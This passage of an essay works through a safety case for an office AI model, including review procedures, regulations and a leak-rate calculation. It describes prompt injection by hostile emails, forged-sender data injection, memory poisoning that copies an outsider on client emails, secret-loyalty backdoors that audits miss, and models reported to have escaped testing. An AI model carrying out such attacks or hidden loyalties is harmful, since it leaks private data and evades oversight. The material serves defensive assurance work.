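| The developer will correct problems within a month | Its written policies | Managers delay the correction for commercial reasons |

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement. The calculation suits harms that take weeks of help from the model. A prompt injection can send a file to an attacker in seconds and needs to work only once, so a promise to fix the problem within a month wouldn't help the victim. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question.

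Their reason for dismissing data poisoning doesn't apply to an office assistant either. They argue that nobody who might poison a model would plausibly want to help amateurs make pathogens, but plenty of people would poison an assistant to steal money.

### How a review works

AI developers have no settled procedure for reviewing safety cases. Combining the process that Buhl and colleagues outline with OpenAI's guidelines gives a review with seven steps:

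1. The developer fixes the version and scope, and hands over the case with the raw test results.
2. Reviewers check the logic by supposing that every sub-claim is true and asking whether the top claim could still be false.
3. They check the evidence by rerunning some of the tests and inspecting the records behind others.
4. Someone who didn't write the case looks for defeaters and records each one.
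5. The developer answers every defeater in writing.
6. The reviewers state how confident they are in each main claim and which doubts remain.
7. Senior managers or a regulator decide, and list the events that would reopen the case.

An internal safety team reviewing a safety case knows the system well but works for the company that wants to release it. Buhl and colleagues note that more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less practical experience with the models. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to have access to the model and the power to demand information. To look for a backdoor, reviewers would also need samples of the training data and ideally the weights, because talking to a model reveals very little about a secret loyalty.

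Reviewers also need to know whether the safeguards still work after release. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google uses a second group of people to check that security controls keep working as intended. A safety case can use the results of such checks as evidence.

A developer can close a defeater in several ways. Suppose a reviewer of the room-booking assistant finds that invitations can carry attachments to outside guests. The developer could remove attachments from the tool, or provide evidence that another control blocks them. It could also narrow the top claim to cover only files marked confidential, if the software can reliably block those. If it does none of these, a named manager has to accept the remaining risk. The developer should keep closed defeaters on record, since a later update may bring one back.

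卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines require a "dissent report", in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI has to begin a planned pause of every affected run.

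Reviewers can express their confidence in words or as a probability. Probabilities make it easier to see how small doubts add up. If a case depends on five sub-claims and the reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be about 77% sure (0.95^5) that all five are true, assuming the doubts are independent. If the doubts aren't independent, the figure could be between 75% and 95%.

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk the claim describes. For example, a reviewer might be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of hostile emails succeed. The 1% is a limit on how often attacks succeed, and the 95% is how much the reviewer trusts that limit, so giving only one number would leave out part of the reviewer's judgment.

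### Objections and evidence

People who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated preparing the case as a paperwork exercise. Buhl and colleagues cite the review as one reason why safety cases need capable reviewers.

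One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's dissent report seems more practical because its author only has to find defeaters, not build a complete opposing case.

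Even a well-argued safety case can become a document that nobody uses, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case makes developers collect evidence throughout development. The reply is fair if the case can change what the company does. To check this, a firm could ask its supplier whether a safety case has ever delayed a release.

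A safety case can also sound more precise than its evidence allows. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a threshold of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, showing this through observation alone would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. Developers therefore have to use models, which depend on guesses such as how long an attacker will persist. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none and suggest choosing pessimistic inputs, but warn that too much pessimism produces false alarms. Publishing a range of risk estimates, along with the guesses that affect it most, would give readers a better idea of what the developer knows.

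The developer usually writes the safety case, although it profits from releasing the system. Other industries accept this arrangement because the developer knows the system best, but their regulators can refuse a licence. Commercial pressure is a problem in AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with OpenAI's executives months before its models escaped from testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

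Reviewers inside a company may also worry about their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI fired them from its safety staff and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but such fear would make a dissent report much less useful. An outside reviewer whom the company can't dismiss would be freer to disagree.

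There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that such evidence is hard to produce, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Their opinion counts for something, but they may be defending a method they have spent years using. Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopted safety cases wouldn't settle the question, because other things, such as inspections and technology, would have changed too. There is even less evidence for AI, where Lee and colleagues describe safety cases as still at a formative stage.

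### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers have to address data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but an assistant that only drafts email usually wouldn't.

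The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Suppliers need to check which date now applies to their product.

The Act comes fairly close to requiring a safety argument. A provider has to show in its technical documents that the system meets the requirements, and has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. But it can address the requirements one by one without connecting the evidence to an overall claim that the system is safe.

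California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a framework every year on how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). Buhl and colleagues distinguish such a framework, which sets out a company's general policy, from a safety case, which is an argument that a particular system is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

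The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models is the closest of the four to requiring a safety case. Developers who sign it must explain why each model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published an example framework, based largely on the code, that covers identifying risks, analysing them and then deciding whether to accept them.

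| Rule or standard | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Adequate security, with documents that demonstrate compliance |
| ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard | Organisations that choose or agree to follow it | A list of security controls |
| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | A company-wide framework, but no safety case for each system |
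| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | An argument that each model's risks are acceptable |

Developers may face stronger requirements later. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The plan doesn't specify those levels or what would count as adequate.

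None of these rules entitles a firm that buys an office assistant to an argument that the assistant is safe for that firm's own use. The firm can ask for one in its contract, or write its own using whatever evidence the supplier will share.

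## A worked safety case for an office assistant

The top claim for the office assistant could be that attackers will cause no more than 100 leaks of private data through version 12 over the next year.

A leak is one occasion when private data reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it. The claim covers a firm with 500 employees whose assistant reads email and shared files, keeps notes and can send messages. It covers attackers up to the level of an organised criminal group, but not states. The firm is imaginary, and the limit of 100 and the inputs to the leak calculation are assumptions.

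### The six premises

The argument for the claim has six premises. The table lists the evidence a developer could offer for each and the verdict a reviewer might reach after hearing the objections.

| Premise | Evidence the developer could offer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no harmful hidden behaviour | Training-data records, a clean backdoor scan, audits | Unsupported |
| What runs is what the firm approved | Hashes and signatures for every part, a log of the model version behind each answer | Supported |
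| Hostile text seldom deceives the model | 600 hostile messages without a success | Partly supported |
| A deceived assistant can do little | Software limits on recipients, links and files, with tests of those limits | Partly supported |
| Memory and add-ons stay trustworthy | Rules on what the assistant can save, source records, pinned add-ons | Partly supported |
| The firm catches bad changes and incidents in time | Reviews of updates, daily test requests, stop drills | Partly supported |

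### The leak calculation

Suppose the firm receives 1,000,000 hostile messages a year. That is eight per employee per working day, which is deliberately pessimistic. If 0.5% of them deceive the model, it attempts 5,000 harmful actions. A permission layer, which is software that checks each tool call before it runs, stops 99% of those actions:

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 50 leaks

This is half the limit. The other half is a margin for leaks that the calculation leaves out, such as those caused by a backdoor or a false note in the assistant's memory.

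The result depends on which actions the 99% covers. Suppose the developer measured it on the actions that all kinds of hostile messages ask for. The permission layer easily stops the actions that clumsy messages ask for, but those messages rarely deceive the model. A plausible supplier invoice is more likely to get past both the model and the layer. If the layer stops only 90% of the actions that follow a successful deception, 500 leaks remain, even though it stops 99% of all the actions in the developer's test.

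Multiplying the two overall rates therefore assumes that the model and the permission layer fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for the chance that one message gets past two safeguards:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting past each safeguard, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, a correlation of just 0.064 raises the expected number of leaks from 50 to 500. A test with 600 messages would probably miss this, because even at the higher rate it would produce only 0.3 leaks on average.

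### Do safeguards fail independently?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent should never take, four language models acting as judges, and a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious text.

| Combination | Predicted misses if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
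| The rules, which miss 13.4%, and one AI judge that misses 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A second AI judge was therefore worth much less than we would expect from its score alone, while the rules added almost as much as they would if they were independent. This is a good reason to build the permission layer from ordinary software instead of another language model. But Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and concludes that the data aren't enough to establish independence, even for the rules.

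The rules also worked badly outside the areas their developers had in mind. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three test collections but 53% in the third, which covered subjects such as cloud services. An allow-list seems safer for the office assistant because it blocks any recipient that nobody has approved, even if nobody foresaw the attack.

When one event defeats several protections, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. For AI safeguards, the common cause can be similar training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Language can be another.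 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if one filter can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, the next probably can't either.

The developer can avoid assuming that the model and the permission layer fail independently by testing the layer only on cases where the model has already been fooled. If the model resisted all 600 hostile messages, there are no such cases, but testers can simulate them by choosing the tool calls themselves, as if they already controlled the model, and trying to get data out. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the 3/n rule puts the layer's failure rate below 1%.

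The reviewer should also ask for a list of every route by which data can leave the firm, with the control that covers each one, because an attacker will reuse any tool call that works. In EchoLeak, the overlooked route was an image in an answer.

The developer should also test the whole assistant with every safeguard running. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a complete set of safeguards, more attacks succeeded than the separate measurements had predicted, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. By the 3/n rule, supporting the top claim directly would take 30,000 hostile messages without a leak, and an automated attacker could feasibly send that many.

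### Hidden behaviour

The strongest objection to the first premise is that audits can miss a secret loyalty completely, as Lamerton and Roger found. When they trained versions with the poisoned examples diluted in more ordinary data, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but no audit method detected it more than 3% of the time, even when the auditor knew who the beneficiary was.

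The developer could reply that inspecting the training data works better, and that scanners find many backdoors with fixed triggers. Both methods are worth using, but neither comes close to showing that a model has no hidden behaviour, so the premise is unsupported.

The developer could replace it with a weaker premise, that a hidden behaviour couldn't get much data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a similar point about the data-stealing models that Zhang and Pei trained. The models' triggers worked more than 94% of the time, but a firm can still cut off the stored details or the outside connection that the theft needs.

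The new premise is easier to support, but it makes the case depend even more on the permission layer. If that layer has a gap, both a backdoored model and a deceived one can use it.

### Whether the approved version is running

The firm can use hashes to check that its own prompt, tools and filters haven't changed, but the model usually runs on the supplier's servers, where the firm can't hash it. Yang requested one model by its general name and received an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the older version was a field in each response that named the model.

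The firm can address this objection by requesting an exact version, recording the version reported with every answer, and blocking answers from any other version. When Yang repeated the test with exact versions, the models that answered matched the ones requested. These checks support the premise if the supplier reports its versions honestly. The safety case should list that honesty as an assumption, and attestation from the supplier's servers would make the assumption safer to rely on.

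### How often hostile text succeeds

The calculation assumes that 0.5% of hostile messages deceive the model. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs at least 600 tests without a failure to support this figure at 95% confidence, because 3/600 = 0.005. If one test message deceives the model, the developer needs about 950 tests, and if two do, about 1,260.

This applies only to attackers like the testers. One safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied let through 3% of one automated attacker's attempts and 19% of another's, even though the second attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget. They tested jailbreaks on a small, old model, so those rates don't apply to the office assistant. But a similar sixfold increase would put the firm well over its limit.

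| Messages that deceive the model | Resulting actions the permission layer stops | Leaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 50 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 500 |
| 3% | 99% | 300 |
| 3% | 90% | 3,000 |

The developer could respond by testing with several kinds of attacker, including skilled people and an automated attacker that the model never trained against. This would make the 0.5% figure more believable, but the premise would still be only partly supported, because a real attacker may think of something new.

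A reviewer should give almost no weight to security instructions in the system prompt. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) tested such instructions on assistants that operate phone apps, where a malicious app tried to obtain data from other apps. The instructions lowered the attack's success rate only from 94.22% to 93.49%. Putting them in the user's own request lowered it to 50.12%, which is still far too high. A reviewer can give more weight to training a model to rank its sources of instructions, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated this on models without tools.

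### What a deceived assistant can do

Besides the independence problem, the most serious objection to the fourth premise is that an attacker can forge information instead of giving instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes emails whose text imitates a separate message from someone else. Assistants built on ChatGPT and Claude gave the wrong name when the user asked who had sent the message. An employee might approve sending a contract because the assistant wrongly tells her that her manager asked for it.

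The developer could have ordinary software read the sender's address from the mail system and show it in every approval request. A permission layer could also block the assistant from sending certain files outside the firm, whoever seems to be asking.

The premise is partly supported. A reviewer can check most software limits by reading the settings and trying to break the limits. Estimating how often employees will approve a harmful request is much harder, and the 99% figure is a guess until someone tests the permission layer as if the model were already deceived.

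### Memory and add-ons

A false note can invalidate the leak calculation, because one hostile message can then cause many leaks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* includes an email that asks an assistant to copy an outside address on all correspondence about a certain client. Suppose the office assistant saves this as a rule and sends ten emails a day about that client. If nobody notices for ten working days, the note causes 100 leaks, which uses up the year's limit.

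The developer could let the assistant save only what the user typed, the rule that worked well in the *Trojan Hippo* tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests checking such a rule by counting how many of its own inferences the assistant saves. The rule has failed if the count is above zero. The permission layer should also check the addresses on the CC line, since a leak to a copied recipient is as harmful as one to the main recipient.

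Pinning an add-on prevents silent changes but doesn't show that the approved version was harmless. The premise is only partly supported, because the memory tests covered only some attacks and someone still has to review each add-on.

### Changes and incidents

No incident team will act quickly enough to stop the first leak, but the developer could argue that the sixth premise only requires the team to limit how many more follow. Suppose an attacker finds an email that always works and sends it to one employee a minute. If the firm stops the assistant after 20 minutes, about 20 employees' data will have leaked. If nobody notices until the evening, the attacker will have reached all 500 employees.

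The firm can support this premise with stop drills that start from a planted leak. But even good drills show only how fast staff stop a leak they notice. The premise is only partly supported, because the firm doesn't know how many leaks its monitoring misses.

### Which evidence expires

The table shows what happens to each kind of evidence after four common changes. "Recheck" means that a short test may be enough.

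| Evidence | New model | New prompt | New tool | New supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data records, backdoor scans and audits | Expires | Stands | Stands | Expires |
| Hashes of approved parts | Replace the model's | Replace the prompt's | Add the tool's | Replace all |
| 600 hostile messages | Expires | Expires | Expires | Expires |
| Tests of the permission layer | Recheck | Stands | Expires | Expires |
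| Tests of what memory saves | Expires | Expires | Expires if the tool can reach memory | Expires |
| The monitor's rates of missed attacks and false alarms | Expires | Recheck | Expires | Expires |
| Stop drills | Recheck | Stands | Expires | Expires |

The permission layer's tests mostly remain valid when the model is replaced because they don't rely on the model behaving well. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), if an updated part still connects to the rest of the system in the same way, developers may need to recheck only that part, but if the connections change, several later claims may fail. Adding a calendar tool that can invite outsiders changes the connections.

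A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged only 4. A firm that used Sonnet as its monitor would have had fewer interruptions after the upgrade and might have thought the monitor had improved.

Lee and colleagues offer a template for showing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The template requires a formal change procedure, no statistically significant decline from the previous version, live measurements within agreed limits, and a record of who approved the update.

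The test for a significant decline is too weak for the office assistant. Suppose the old version resisted all 600 hostile messages and the new one failed on four. That difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.12), yet the new version's failure rate is about 0.67%, which is above the assumed 0.5%. The new version should have to meet the original limit, whatever the old version scored.

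### Safety cases that update themselves

People have traditionally maintained safety cases by hand, for products that changed slowly. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that this may be impractical for AI agents, whose prompts, tools and models can change quickly. Several researchers therefore propose software that tracks which evidence still applies.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* builds this into the development pipeline, the automated process that assembles, tests and releases a system. Each test produces a machine-readable record of the property tested, the method, the conditions and the result, along with the hash of the tested file. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches, and the old result doesn't count for the new file.

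The pipeline then combines these records using three kinds of rule:

- A propagation rule estimates how a change affects a property. In Zhao's example, a chatbot has 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. Adding 2,000 that are 80% accurate gives a combined accuracy of 92%.
- An aggregation rule combines parts that work side by side. If two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6.
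- A dependency rule makes one claim rely on others. The claim that the chatbot is truthful counts only if its documents and its search function have both passed their tests.

When one part changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it. The checks continue after release. In the chatbot example, the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 5%. The policy alerts engineers when that share exceeds 3% and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%.

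This would save a lot of work, but average accuracy is better at detecting accidents than attacks. Suppose five of the 2,000 new documents contain false bank details and closely match the question an employee will ask. The average hardly changes, but the employee gets the attacker's answer. Automatically returning to an old version also has the usual risks of a rollback.

*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides whether a company can still rely on an AI tool that checks code for bugs. When the tool's model changed from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the system rejected the old model's results and reported "inconclusive" until it had results for the new one. The company decides in advance whether "inconclusive" blocks the work or allows a recorded exception. For the office assistant,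 an "inconclusive" result should at least stop messages from leaving the firm.

Recalculating the verdict took about a millisecond for one case and at most 1.62 seconds for 1,000. These times exclude collecting new evidence, which takes longer. If each of the 600 hostile messages takes 30 seconds to test, the assistant's verdict will stay inconclusive for five hours. Lupo and colleagues also note that their system can't correct a wrong label in the test data, so a quickly recalculated verdict can still be wrong.

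Another proposal, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026), updates confidence in a claim while the system is in use. Confidence rises while a safety measurement stays within its limits and falls promptly after a violation. Herd and Heinemann demonstrate the method on a simulated driving aid that detects construction cones. The method is less suited to backdoors, because an attacker can wait to trigger one while confidence in the claim grows.

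Some decisions can't be made by measurement alone. Zhao suggests that experts sign written reviews of these decisions, and that the pipeline block any release that lacks them. For the office assistant, a person has to decide whether 100 leaks a year is acceptable, which attackers to include, and whether the argument omits a way for information to leave the firm. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used language models to review safety cases and concluded that a human should stay involved. A model from the same family as the assistant would be a particularly poor reviewer, because the two may miss the same problems.

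### The reviewer's decision

A sensible reviewer would approve the assistant only with conditions, because the evidence doesn't show that leaks would stay within the limit of 100. The calculated total is half the limit, but it comes from a multiplication that nobody has tested. A slightly different attacker or a small correlation between failures could make the total six or ten times larger.

Refusal would be right if the firm needed the assistant to send any file to any address. The permission layer would then have little to enforce, and the case relies on it to contain deceived models, backdoors and false memories alike. But this firm can accept tighter limits and still get useful summaries, searches and drafts. The reviewer would set five conditions:

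1. The assistant sends messages only to approved addresses. Employees send everything else themselves.
2. It can't open payroll, medical or legal files. The limit counts a leaked lunch invitation and a leaked medical record equally, so the worst leaks need separate protection.
3. Before release, testers choose the tool calls themselves and fail to get data out in 300 varied attempts. Some of them come from outside the developer, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends for people who look for flaws in a safety case.
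4. The assistant saves only what the user typed, and the firm reviews and pins every add-on.
5. Software blocks any model version the firm hasn't approved. When evidence expires, the assistant can write drafts but not send them until new tests are complete.

The developer would also have to replace the premise that the model has no hidden behaviour with the claim that any hidden behaviour couldn't send data to an unapproved address.

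The firm could then start by giving the assistant to 50 employees for three months. The original calculation predicts about one leak in that time, while the version with correlated failures predicts about twelve. If the firm found five or more leaks, the original calculation would almost certainly be wrong, and the reviewer should withdraw the approval. Finding none would be reassuring only if the firm had also planted some test leaks and its monitoring had caught them.
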